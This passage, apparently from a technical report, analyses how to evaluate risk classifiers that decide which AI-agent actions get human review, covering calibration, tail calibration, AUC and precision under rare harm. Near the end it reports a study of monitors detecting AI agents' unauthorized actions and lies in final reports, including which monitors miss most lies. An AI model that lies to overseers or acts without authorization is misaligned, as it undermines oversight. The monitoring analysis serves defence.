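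In a simulation with five customer-service scenarios, a simple cap allowed about 75% of the agent's requested authority (a weighted share of its actions) and led to an average loss of $287. A reserve budget of 700 units allowed 77% and led to an average loss of $147. Five scenarios are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

In Chen's database experiment, the budget prevented the worst action, deleting a table, only when it was too small to cover the required reserve of about 6,400 units. With a budget of 6,250, no agent deleted a table, but with 6,500, agents did so in 53% of the runs. Caps can also fail if an agent divides one large refund into several small ones, so Chen's design treats the parts as a single refund when it calculates the reserve.

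## Calibration where probabilities are small and losses large

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a given percentage error in the probability distorts it as much as the same percentage error in the size. For the costliest actions, the probability of a loss is tiny, and the usual checks on a classifier are poor at detecting errors in probabilities that small.

### Thresholds for large losses

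Under the review rule derived earlier, a $20 review that always stops a harmful action is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds $20 divided by the possible loss.

| Possible loss | Review if the probability of harm is above | Compared with the base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% | 20 times as high |
| $10,000 | 0.2% | twice as high |
| $100,000 | 0.02% | one fifth |
| $1 million | 0.002% | one fiftieth |
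| $10 million | 0.0002% | one five-hundredth |

When an action could lose more than $20,000, the risk threshold for review is below the base rate, so even an action of average risk deserves a review. To let an action that could lose $10 million run without review, the company has to know that fewer than one in 500,000 such actions is harmful, which takes far more test cases than most developers have.

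When potential losses are large, even a tiny error in the estimated probability of harm can be expensive. Suppose the classifier assigns a 0.0001% probability of harm to an action that could cause a $10 million loss, when the true probability is 0.001%. The estimate is off by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but it leads the company to calculate an expected loss of $10 instead of $100 and skip a $20 review.

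AUC cannot reveal such errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every probability, for example, leaves the order and the AUC unchanged. For the $2,000 refund with a 30% chance of fraud, squaring lowers the probability to 9% and the expected loss from $600 to $180. For the server change with a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 million outage, it lowers the probability to 0.0001% and the expected loss from $5,000 to $5. Reviewers who rank by expected loss would then check the refund before the server change.

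Dividing every probability by ten would do less damage because the queue would stay in the right order, as it would with a uniform error in the loss estimates.

### Expected calibration error

Developers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort actions into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of its actions that are harmful, and average the differences:

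ECE = (n_1/N)·|h_1 − s_1| + … + (n_K/N)·|h_K − s_K|,

where bin k contains n_k of the N actions, with an average score of s_k and a harmful share of h_k.

Suppose the company's classifier gives 990,000 of the month's 1,000,000 actions a score of 0.001%, but 0.01% of them are harmful. The scores of the other 10,000 actions are perfectly calibrated. Then

ECE = 0.99 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.00009.

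That looks almost perfect. Yet the scores imply about 10 harmful actions in the large group, and there are 99.

Because of this tenfold error, the company wrongly skips reviews of actions in the large group that could lose between $200,000 and $2 million. For a potential loss of $1 million, for instance, the true expected loss is $100, but the company calculates $10. Below $200,000, a review would not be worthwhile even at the true probability, and above $2 million, even the understated probability justifies one.

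ECE can also be lower for the worse of two classifiers. A second classifier might be exactly right about the 990,000 actions but give each of the other 10,000 a score of 11% when 9% are harmful. Its ECE is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, more than twice the first classifier's. But it overstates the probability of harm in the small group by less than a quarter, which would change few decisions.

ECE measures absolute differences, so at low probabilities it can be small even when the relative error is large. A better check for the company is to divide the number of harmful actions in each bin by the number expected from the scores. In the large group this ratio is 99 to 9.9, or 10. A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. For example, one that gives every action the base rate of 0.1% has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

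### Equal scores and unequal losses

A bin with no calibration error can still contain actions whose risk is seriously underestimated. Suppose 10,000 actions have a score of 1%, and 100 of them are harmful, which matches the score. If 100 of the 10,000 actions have access to production systems and 20 of those are harmful, the rate of harm in that group is 20 times the score.

| | Actions | Score | Harmful actions | Share that is harmful |
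|---|---|---|---|---|
| With production access | 100 | 1% | 20 | 20% |
| Without production access | 9,900 | 1% | 80 | 0.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

The score is right on average, but it underestimates the probability of harm by a factor of 20 for actions with production access, where losses are largest. If a harmful action costs $100,000 with production access and $1,000 without it, the total losses predicted from the scores are $199,000, while the actual losses are $2.08 million.

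The mistake also affects the order of reviews. A production action with a true expected loss of $20,000 has an expected loss of only $1,000 when calculated from its score. It therefore ranks behind a $50,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud, which has an expected loss of $2,500.

### Calibration within loss tiers

To find such errors, the company can check calibration separately for actions with different possible losses:

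1. Before each action runs, estimate its possible loss and assign the action to a tier, such as $10,000 to $100,000.
2. Add up the scores in each tier, which gives the number of harmful actions that the classifier implies.
3. Divide the actual number of harmful actions by that sum.

A ratio above 1 means the scores are too low. In the example, the ratio is 20 for actions with production access (20 harmful actions, where the scores implied 1) and about 0.8 for the others (80, where the scores implied 99).

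With enough data, the company can also divide each tier by score, with a boundary at the review threshold. The review decision for a $1,000 action is the same whether the probability of harm is 0.001% or 0.1%, because both are well below its 2% threshold. For a $1 million action, the threshold lies between those two probabilities.

The tiers have to be based on losses estimated in advance, because harmless actions cause no loss. A tier of "actions that lost more than $1 million" would contain only harmful actions, so any score below 100% would look too low.

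Counting harmful actions within a tier is also more reliable than comparing total dollars, because a single disaster can determine the total. But the top tier may have only a few harmful actions a year, so even its count will be a rough guide.

### Why classifiers misstate rare probabilities

Some errors in small probabilities are systematic. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied a standard method that turns a weighted sum of inputs, xβ, into a probability:

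π = 1 / (1 + e^(−xβ)).

In "Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data," the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng use a dataset with 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year. The pair was at war in 1,042 of them (0.34%). When events are this rare, they found, logistic regression can sharply underestimate their probability, even with thousands of observations. The estimated weights are biased, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from them adds a further error in the same direction.

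Ignoring uncertainty can make a probability estimate too low. As a simplified example, suppose a model's best estimate of the probability of harm is 0.01%, but the data are so sparse that 0.1% and 0.001% are equally plausible. The average of those two is about 0.05%, five times the best estimate. For an action that could lose $100,000, using the average raises the expected loss from $10 to about $50, enough to justify a $20 review.

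The difficulty comes from having few events, not from a low base rate itself. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, compares three datasets in which 2% of cases are events. He considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, 200 in 10,000 possibly adequate, and 2,000 in 100,000 ample. With about 12,000 harmful actions a year, the company's classifier as a whole should be safe from this bias, but it has far fewer examples of any one kind of disaster, such as the mistaken resets of production databases, which happen about 60 times a year.

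Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) report in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* that probabilities from supervised learning are systematically too low for the rarer class. Low scores for harmful actions don't prove this error, because when harm is rare and hard to predict, even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives low scores to most of the harmful actions.

### What resampling does to the scores

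Developers often deal with rare events by training on all the harmful actions and a small random sample of the harmless ones. This is efficient because the rare cases carry most of the information. King and Zeng estimate that it can save researchers up to 99% of their variable data collection costs. But the resulting probabilities need correction because, as *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) explains, the training data has a different distribution from new cases.

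In principle the correction is simple. If the developer keeps a share k of the harmless actions, the odds of harm in the training data are 1/k times too high, so

correct odds = k × odds from the classifier.

The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose the company trains on 1,000 harmful actions and 1,000 of its 999,000 harmless ones, so k is about 0.1%.

| Score after balanced training | Corrected probability of harm |
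|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |

Without the correction, a $1,000 refund scored at 50% appears to have an expected loss of $500, when the true figure is $1. The correction does not change AUC. Giving harmful actions more weight in training, as in the class weighting that Wu tested on card fraud, inflates the odds in the same way.

The formula is accurate only if the model's estimates on the resampled data are accurate. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* reports that tree-based models can overestimate the share of positive cases, and that the estimate depends on the model's settings.

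The sampling can also go wrong. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The two groups differ in their inclination to seek medical care as well as in their health, and a model may confuse the two differences. The company would make the same mistake if it drew its examples of harmful actions from incident reports across the firm and its examples of harmless ones from a single department's logs.

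### Recalibration with few events

A developer can also correct scores after training by comparing them with outcomes in a separate set of actions. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the original score s as its only input:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b))).

The method estimates only two numbers, a and b, so it can work with relatively few harmful actions, but it assumes a curve of a particular shape, which can be wrong after resampling. With k at 0.1%, a curve that is correct at scores of 10% and 90% would turn a score of 99.9% into about 1.5%, when the correct probability is 50%. Using the logarithm of the odds as the input instead of the score avoids this particular problem, because resampling adds a constant to the log odds. Platt scaling remains popular for calibrating scores after resampling, but *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling*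 identifies limitations and proposes ways to address them.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It divides the ranked actions into steps and gives every action in a step the same probability, the share of them that proved harmful. This flexibility is a weakness when harmful actions are few. A set with three can produce at most four different probabilities, one of which may be zero.

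If the 300,000 lowest-scoring actions in the calibration set all happened to be harmless, isotonic regression would give any new action with such a score a probability of harm of exactly 0%. Its expected loss would then be $0, even if it could lose $10 million, and no reviewer would check it. To prevent this, a developer who uses isotonic regression needs to set a minimum probability.

Neither method can correct the probabilities in the production example if its only input is the score, because all 10,000 actions have the same score and would receive the same corrected probability. The company could let b in Platt scaling differ between loss tiers. With 20 harmful actions out of 100, the production tier has enough data to show that 1% is far too low. A tier with only one or two harmful actions would have too little data for a reliable correction of its own.

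### Tail calibration

So far the company has estimated the probability of harm and the size of the loss separately. It could instead forecast an action's loss as a probability distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to check such forecasts for numerical outcomes, such as millimeters of rain or dollars lost.

Let Y be the outcome and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t. A forecast has tail calibration if it meets two conditions as the threshold t rises toward the largest possible outcome. The occurrence condition is

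P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1,

where E[1 − F(t)] is the average forecast probability of exceeding t. In a set of past cases, this means dividing the number of outcomes above t by the sum of their forecast probabilities. A ratio of 5 means that such outcomes occur five times as often as forecast.

The severity condition concerns how large the outcomes above t are:

Let Y be the loss from an action, F its forecast cumulative distribution, and t a loss threshold. The forecast is calibrated for the size of extreme losses if P(Z_t ≤ u | Y > t) → u for every u from 0 to 1 as t rises toward the largest possible loss, where Z_t = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). Z_t is the forecast probability that a loss above t would be no larger than the one observed, so the condition means that these probabilities become uniformly distributed among losses above t as t rises.

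Z_t is the position of the outcome within the forecast distribution of outcomes above t. If Z_t is 0.9, then under the forecast an outcome above t had a 10% chance of being larger than the one observed. If the forecast severity is right, a tenth of the outcomes above t will have a Z_t above 0.9.

Suppose the company forecasts the correct number of losses above $1 million but uses a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 when the true index is 1.2. The forecast puts 10% of these losses above $3.2 million, but 25% exceed that amount. The average loss above $1 million is $6 million instead of the forecast $2 million. The occurrence ratio is 1 at the $1 million threshold, so only the severity condition reveals the error. A forecast can also have the right severity and be wrong by any factor about how often large losses occur, so Allen and colleagues require both conditions.

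A common form of ordinary calibration provably does not guarantee tail calibration. It requires that a tenth of all outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point, half fall below its 50% point, and so on. A stricter form does guarantee tail calibration. It requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution, which is hard to check in practice.

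In a real example, Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Two statistical models corrected the output of a weather model, one with a light-tailed logistic distribution and the other with a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. Both were well calibrated overall, but for heavy rain the logistic model's tail was much too light, while the other model did well in the diagnostic plots.

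The extreme value model did less well in formal tests. These found significant errors in severity at thresholds of 5 and 10 millimeters, though not at 15, and weak evidence of an error in occurrence at 15. But the logistic model decisively failed both the severity and occurrence tests at 10 and 15 millimeters. Its average accuracy was about 1% better, so a developer who chose by that measure would have picked the model with the poorly calibrated tail.

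### From yes/no scores to forecasts of loss

These conditions do not apply directly to a risk score, because the score forecasts a yes-or-no outcome. If Y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, every threshold on Y between 0 and 1 selects the same actions. The occurrence ratio is then the number of harmful actions divided by the sum of the scores, which shows only whether the scores are right on average. The severity condition is uninformative, because Y is 1 for every harmful action, however large the loss.

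The company can obtain a forecast of loss by combining the score p with a distribution for the loss L if the action is harmful:

P(loss > t) = p × P(L > t).

In the worked example, an action of average risk has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and a harmful action has about a 0.025% chance of costing more than $1 million. The chance that an action causes a loss that large is therefore about one in four million, which implies three such losses over 12 million actions a year. If nine occurred, the occurrence ratio would be 3, but that ratio alone would not show whether the error came from the scores or the loss distribution. Checking calibration within loss tiers would help to identify the source.

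Allen and colleagues extend their method by grouping forecasts according to information available beforehand and checking tail calibration in each group, which resembles a check by tier. In one simulation, a forecaster who ignored a relevant variable had good tail calibration overall but not within the groups, much like the classifier that ignores production access.

The stricter versions of tail calibration assume that the largest possible outcome does not depend on what the forecaster knows about the case. This is a problem for payments, because a $500 payment cannot lose $1 million. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be restrictive, for instance when only some insurance customers could make a large claim, and they leave the details of an extension to future work. It is more practical for the company to check the conditions at a fixed threshold, such as $100,000. A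 lower threshold provides more cases but less information about the most extreme losses.

### Why average scores miss the tail

Forecasters usually compare models with a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The rainfall comparison used a proper rule called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

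CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where y is the outcome and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

A proper rule rewards honest forecasts, but it can barely penalize a wrong tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. Their argument mixes the true distribution G with a small share λ of a distribution H that has a heavier tail:

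F_λ = (1 − λ)·G + λ·H.

Forecasting F_λ instead of G raises the expected penalty by at most a constant times λ/(1 − λ), so the increase approaches zero as λ does. But for any positive λ, however small, the heavier tail of H eventually dominates, and F_λ has the same tail index as H.

Suppose true losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and an index of 2, and the forecast gives 99.9% weight to that distribution and 0.1% to a Pareto distribution with the same minimum and an index of 1.2. The forecast probability of a loss above $10 million is then about 2.6 times the true probability. For a loss above $1 billion, it is about 64 times the true probability, and the ratio keeps growing with the size of the loss.

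Allen and colleagues show that combining several scoring rules does not avoid the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function always makes the true tail index the unique best answer, so developers cannot reliably rank estimates of the index by their average scores.

The theorem concerns forecasts whose tails are too heavy, but a tail that is too light usually costs a company more. The rainfall comparison shows that an average score can also favor forecasts with too light a tail. The theorem is also about the extreme limit, which may matter less than the figures a company needs for its decisions. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that scoring rules are better suited to high quantiles, such as the loss that only one harmful action in 1,000 exceeds, and to expected shortfall, the average loss beyond such a quantile.

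Several estimates for cyber losses suggest a tail index of 1 or below, in which case expected shortfall is infinite. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Average scores can be insensitive to the tail, but judging forecasts only on the cases that turned out to be extreme rewards bad forecasts, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and compared three forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, the "unconditional" one knew only the overall distribution, and the "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

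| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes | Weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster was by far the worst overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. Anyone who expects to be judged only after a disaster therefore has a reason to predict disasters all the time. But when the predictable part of the outcomes was large enough compared with the noise, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme cases.

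*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how even calibrated forecasts look too mild if an evaluator selects cases by their outcome. Suppose 10,000 of the company's server changes each have a score of 0.01%, and one causes a $10 million outage. Investigators who look only at that change will conclude that the classifier failed, but one outage in 10,000 changes is the rate the scores implied. To check calibration, they would need to look at all the actions with similar scores and possible losses, including the harmless ones. They might still find that the company should have reviewed the change, because its expected loss was $1,000.

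Giving harmful cases extra weight in the evaluation creates the same incentive in a milder form. Suppose errors on harmful actions count ten times as much under a proper scoring rule for probabilities. For an action with a true probability p, the score with the lowest expected penalty is then

10p / (10p + 1 − p),

or about 9% when p is 1%. This is the same distortion that resampling causes when a developer keeps a tenth of the harmless actions.

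Lerch and colleagues recommend weighting parts of the forecast distribution instead of the outcomes. The weighted CRPS in the table is

∫ w(z)·(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

with a weight w(z) of 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. It includes every case, so a forecaster who predicts a large outcome that does not occur pays a penalty. This restores the right order, with the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. But weighting does not necessarily make it easier to tell good forecasts from bad ones. In tests comparing a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, the unweighted logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast by how unlikely it made the outcome, was at least competitive with the weighted scores.

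Loss recall also depends only on harmful actions, but a fixed review budget removes the incentive to exaggerate risk, because flagging one action means leaving another unchecked.

### Training for tail calibration

Developers can also try to improve tail calibration during training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested this on three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They counted wind speeds above 12.5 meters per second, roughly the top 2.5% of the training data, as extreme. Three kinds of model trained in the usual way, by minimizing the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), all had poor tail calibration, including the more flexible neural networks.

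Wessel and colleagues then added a term to the training loss. In one version, the term directly penalized errors in tail calibration at the 12.5 threshold, for both occurrence and severity. In another, the term was the weighted CRPS. The table shows how much each measure changed compared with ordinary training, at one strength of the added term. Positive figures are improvements.

| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
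|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Linear model | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Neural network that generates possible outcomes | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
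| Neural network that generates possible outcomes | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

The tail penalty worsened overall calibration in every model. The linear model's 187% deterioration started from good overall calibration, and in absolute terms its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. The weighted CRPS was a better compromise, improving both overall and tail calibration in the two neural networks, though only barely in one of them.

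A penalty on severity alone improved forecasts of how strong the extreme winds would be, but it severely worsened every other measure because it did not discourage wrong forecasts of how often such winds would occur.

Wessel and colleagues also trained each type of neural network 100 times, varying only the randomness of training. Within each type, the 100 networks had similar CRPS values and overall calibration but very different tail calibration. If loss forecasts behave the same way, the company could retrain its model and get much worse forecasts of its largest losses while its usual measures barely changed. Adding the tail penalty or the weighted CRPS made tail calibration much more similar across the 100 networks.

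## Precision when harmful actions are very rare

Only one action in 1,000 is harmful, so most of the actions the company's reviewers check will be harmless, even if the classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated. Precision, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, depends on the base rate, which does not affect AUC. It also depends on how the classifier performs at very low false-positive rates, which make up a tiny part of the ROC curve.

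### Precision and the base rate

Let π be the base rate, R the count recall and F the false-positive rate. A share π·R of all actions is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)·F is harmless and flagged, so

precision = π·R / (π·R + (1 − π)·F).

Flagging an action multiplies its odds of being harmful by R/F. The table shows the effect for a classifier with a count recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, for which R/F is 50.

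| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

The classifier's precision would be 98% on a balanced test set, but at the company's base rate, 95% of reviews would find no harmful action. Even a classifier that caught every harmful action at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of only 9.1%.

The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, its precision would be 66%. With false alarms on 1 in 1,000 harmless records, precision would fall to about 2%. Catching only 70% of the intrusions,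 with false alarms still at 1 in 100,000, would lower precision only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

Claude Code's auto mode illustrates his point. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 would imply a precision of 1.1% for the first stage alone and 17% for both stages together. The second stage raises precision by cutting false alarms about twentyfold, although it also lowers recall.

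### The part of the ROC curve that the company uses

The company can review 10,000 actions a month and has 999,000 harmless ones, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than 1%. AUC is the area under the ROC curve across all false-positive rates, from 0 to 100%. The part up to 1% is 0.01 wide and at most 1 high, so it contributes at most 0.01 to AUC. If AUC is 0.95, at least 0.94 of it comes from thresholds that flag more actions than the company can review.

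A standard model of scores shows how much this can hide. Suppose that the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of harmful actions have the same spread but a mean of d. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

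where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUC of 0.95 requires d to be about 2.33. Count recall at a false-positive rate F is

R = Φ(d − z),

where z is the score that a share F of harmless actions exceeds. For a rate of 1%, z is also about 2.33, so count recall is Φ(0), or 50%. The classifier flags about 500 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones, and its precision is 4.8%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, count recall is 22% and precision 18%. (The 1% setting slightly exceeds the budget. With exactly 10,000 reviews, count recall is about 49%.)

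If losses are unrelated to scores, the classifier also misses half of the expected loss at the 1% setting, or $3 million a month. It ranks half of the harmful actions too low to be reviewed, but it doesn't rank costly ones lower than the rest, so its loss-weighted AUC is 0.95 on average, the same as its ordinary AUC. The costliest action of the month has a 50% chance of running without review, and the chance that all ten of the costliest are reviewed is about 1 in 1,000. At the 0.1% setting, the classifier misses 78% of the expected loss.

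On this model, even a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 would let through 17% of the expected loss at the 1% setting, or about $1 million a month.

AUC also barely changes when performance within the budget collapses. In the example with an AUC of 0.95, the area under the curve up to a 1% false positive rate contributes only about 0.004. If the highest-scoring 1% of harmless actions moved above every harmful action, count recall at the 1% setting would fall from 50% to zero, but AUC would fall only from 0.950 to 0.946.

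### Measures limited to the budget

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average count recall over the range, which is easier to interpret. In the normal example, the partial AUC up to 1% is 0.0038, so count recall averages 38% over that range. This is useful if the company doesn't yet know how many reviewers it will have.

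If the review budget is fixed, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a more direct measure. Like AUC, it does not depend on the base rate, so a developer can measure it on a test set with extra harmful actions, then calculate precision from the recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate expected in deployment. The test set still needs many harmless actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 500 harmless actions produce only five false positives, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

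Precision within the budget is the share of harmful actions among the 10,000 highest-scoring actions. With 1,000 harmful actions a month, it cannot exceed 10%, so a precision of 5% means the classifier found half of them. For a given set of actions and budget, precision and count recall rank classifiers in the same order.

The three classifiers in the next table all have an AUC of 0.95.

| Classifier | Average count recall up to 1% | Count recall at 1% | Precision at 1% |
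|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, as above | 38% | 50% | 4.8% |
| Ranks 90% of harmful actions above everything else and scatters the rest at random | 90% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Ranks 5% of harmless actions above every harmful one, and the other 95% below | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the size of the loss from a harmful action is unrelated to its score, the expected monthly loss from missed actions is $3 million with the normal scores, $0.6 million with the classifier that ranks 90% of harmful actions at the top, and the full $6 million with the classifier that ranks harmless actions at the top.

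### The area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against count recall. Many researchers recommend the area under this curve instead of AUC when the positive class is rare. For the normal scores, the area is about 0.13 at the company's base rate, compared with 0.95 on a balanced test set. The lower value at least shows that most alarms would be false.

However, it is no general remedy for rare classes, according to McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They write both areas as averages over thresholds t, where each threshold is the score of a random harmful action:

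AUC = 1 − average of F(t)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [F(t) / share of all actions that score above t].

AUC weights all false positives equally. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few actions, because it divides the false-positive rate by the share of actions flagged.

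Suppose a harmful action ranks just below a harmless one and the developer swaps them. AUC rises by the same tiny amount wherever in the ranking this happens. Moving a harmful action from second place to first raises precision at its rank from 50% to 100%, while moving the 500th harmful action from place 10,001 to place 10,000 raises precision at its rank only from 4.9995% to 5%. The first swap therefore adds about 100,000 times as much to the area under the precision-recall curve.

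The swap at the top doesn't help the company, because reviewers check both actions anyway. The swap at place 10,000 brings a harmful action into the set they can review. Neither area gives special weight to that cutoff.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how people will use the classifier rather than on how rare the positive class is. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are expensive, as when only the most promising molecules go on to costly laboratory tests. They prefer AUC when misses are serious, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and ranking errors among the highest-scoring cases won't change which cases are missed. The company fits neither case well, because its misses are serious but its review budget keeps the threshold high.

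They also prove that, under certain conditions, the area under the precision-recall curve favors groups with high base rates. As one group's base rate approaches zero, the single correction that raises the area most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but the bias tended to grow as the difference in base rates increased.

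In the earlier example, a developer who chose models by the area under the precision-recall curve might therefore improve the ranking of refunds, where errors are frequent and cheap, but neglect migrations, where failures are rare and costly.

McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is better than the area under the ROC curve for rare classes, and 167 of those papers cited no source for the claim. The researchers don't object to reporting both areas or the full curves.

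### An example from AI agents

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of language models to predict whether an AI agent's next action would be unauthorized. They tested it on pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether the owner of a computer cluster allows others to stop it, and reported both AUC and results at particular thresholds.

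Fayyazi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.941 for actions about to run, on a test set of 43,210 actions, of which 3,079 (7.1%) were violations. They set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 10% of authorized critical actions, which would be violations without permission. On new tasks, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of authorized critical actions, depending on the model. They also report an AUC of 0.96 when one model, Gemma-4, monitored itself, with a false alarm in 4.4% of episodes.

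If the classifier had a count recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision would be about 41% at a base rate of 7.1%. At the company's base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.9%, and it would flag about 100,000 actions a month, ten times as many as reviewers can check.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because authorized critical actions are the harmless actions most likely to look like violations. If only 20,000 of the company's actions were critical, those 20,000 would cause about 2,000 false alarms. The number of other false alarms would depend on the false-positive rate for the remaining 980,000 actions, which can't be determined from the AUC of 0.985 against ordinary actions.

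In another part of the study, Fayyazi and colleagues predicted whether an agent would lie in its final report. They combined several classifiers of internal activations and compared the combined classifier with a classifier trained on the agent's text and with two language-model monitors, one of which read the agent's reasoning.

| Method | AUC | Lies caught at 10% false alarms | Lies caught at 5% false alarms |
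|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.85 | 60% | 48% |
| Classifier trained on text | 0.82 | 55% | 32% |
| Monitor that reads actions only | 0.70 | 29% | 20% |
| Monitor that also reads the reasoning | 0.68 | 11% | 5% |

The two monitors have nearly the same AUC, but the one that reads only actions catches several times as many lies at a 5% false-alarm rate. The other monitor does no better than chance at either false-alarm rate. These estimates are imprecise because the data included only 65 lies. The comparison is also inexact because the AUCs compare episodes of the same task, while the thresholds apply across tasks.

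### When low precision is worth paying for

As *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, acting on every alarm is costly when most are false, but ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. How low precision can fall before reviews stop paying for themselves depends on the losses they prevent:

break-even precision = cost of a review / mean loss averted per harmful action reviewed.

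For the company, this is $20 / $6,000, or about 0.33%. Reviews break even if one in 300 finds a harmful action, and a precision of 4.8% is more than 14 times that rate.

The next table extends the normal example to more thresholds, under the same assumptions that losses are unrelated to scores and that reviewers stop every harmful action they check.

| False-positive rate | Reviews per month | Count recall | Precision | Review costs | Expected loss averted | Net saving |
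|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 22% | 18% | $0.02 million | $1.33 million | $1.31 million |
| 1% | 10,500 | 50% | 4.8% | $0.21 million | $3.00 million | $2.79 million |
| 4.6% | 47,000 | 74% | 1.6% | $0.94 million | $4.44 million | $3.50 million |
| 10% | 101,000 | 85% | 0.8% | $2.02 million | $5.11 million | $3.10 million |

The threshold with the highest precision saves the least money. The net saving is largest at a false-positive rate of about 4.6%, which suggests the company should hire more reviewers.

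At a rate of 10%, precision is still above break-even, but the net saving is lower. Precision is an average over all flagged actions, and the last ones added as the threshold falls are much less likely to be harmful than the first. The company should lower the threshold only until the next action to be flagged has a 0.33% chance of being harmful, which happens at a rate of 4.6%.

The break-even precision is only as reliable as the estimate of the mean loss. If the tail index were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the mean loss would be $11,000 and the break-even precision would be 0.18%.

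The company needs to report loss recall alongside precision because precision doesn't account for the size of losses. For example, one classifier might fill the 10,000 reviews with the 500 harmful actions that cause the smallest losses and 9,500 harmless ones, while another might find only the 50 harmful actions that cause the largest losses.

| | Finds the cheapest 500 | Finds the costliest 50 |
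|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5% | 0.5% |
| Loss recall | 11% | 61% |
| Mean loss averted per harmful action | $1,300 | $73,000 |
| Break-even precision | 1.5% | 0.03% |

The classifier with a tenth of the precision prevents more than five times the loss.

### Whether reviewers miss more when harmful actions are rare

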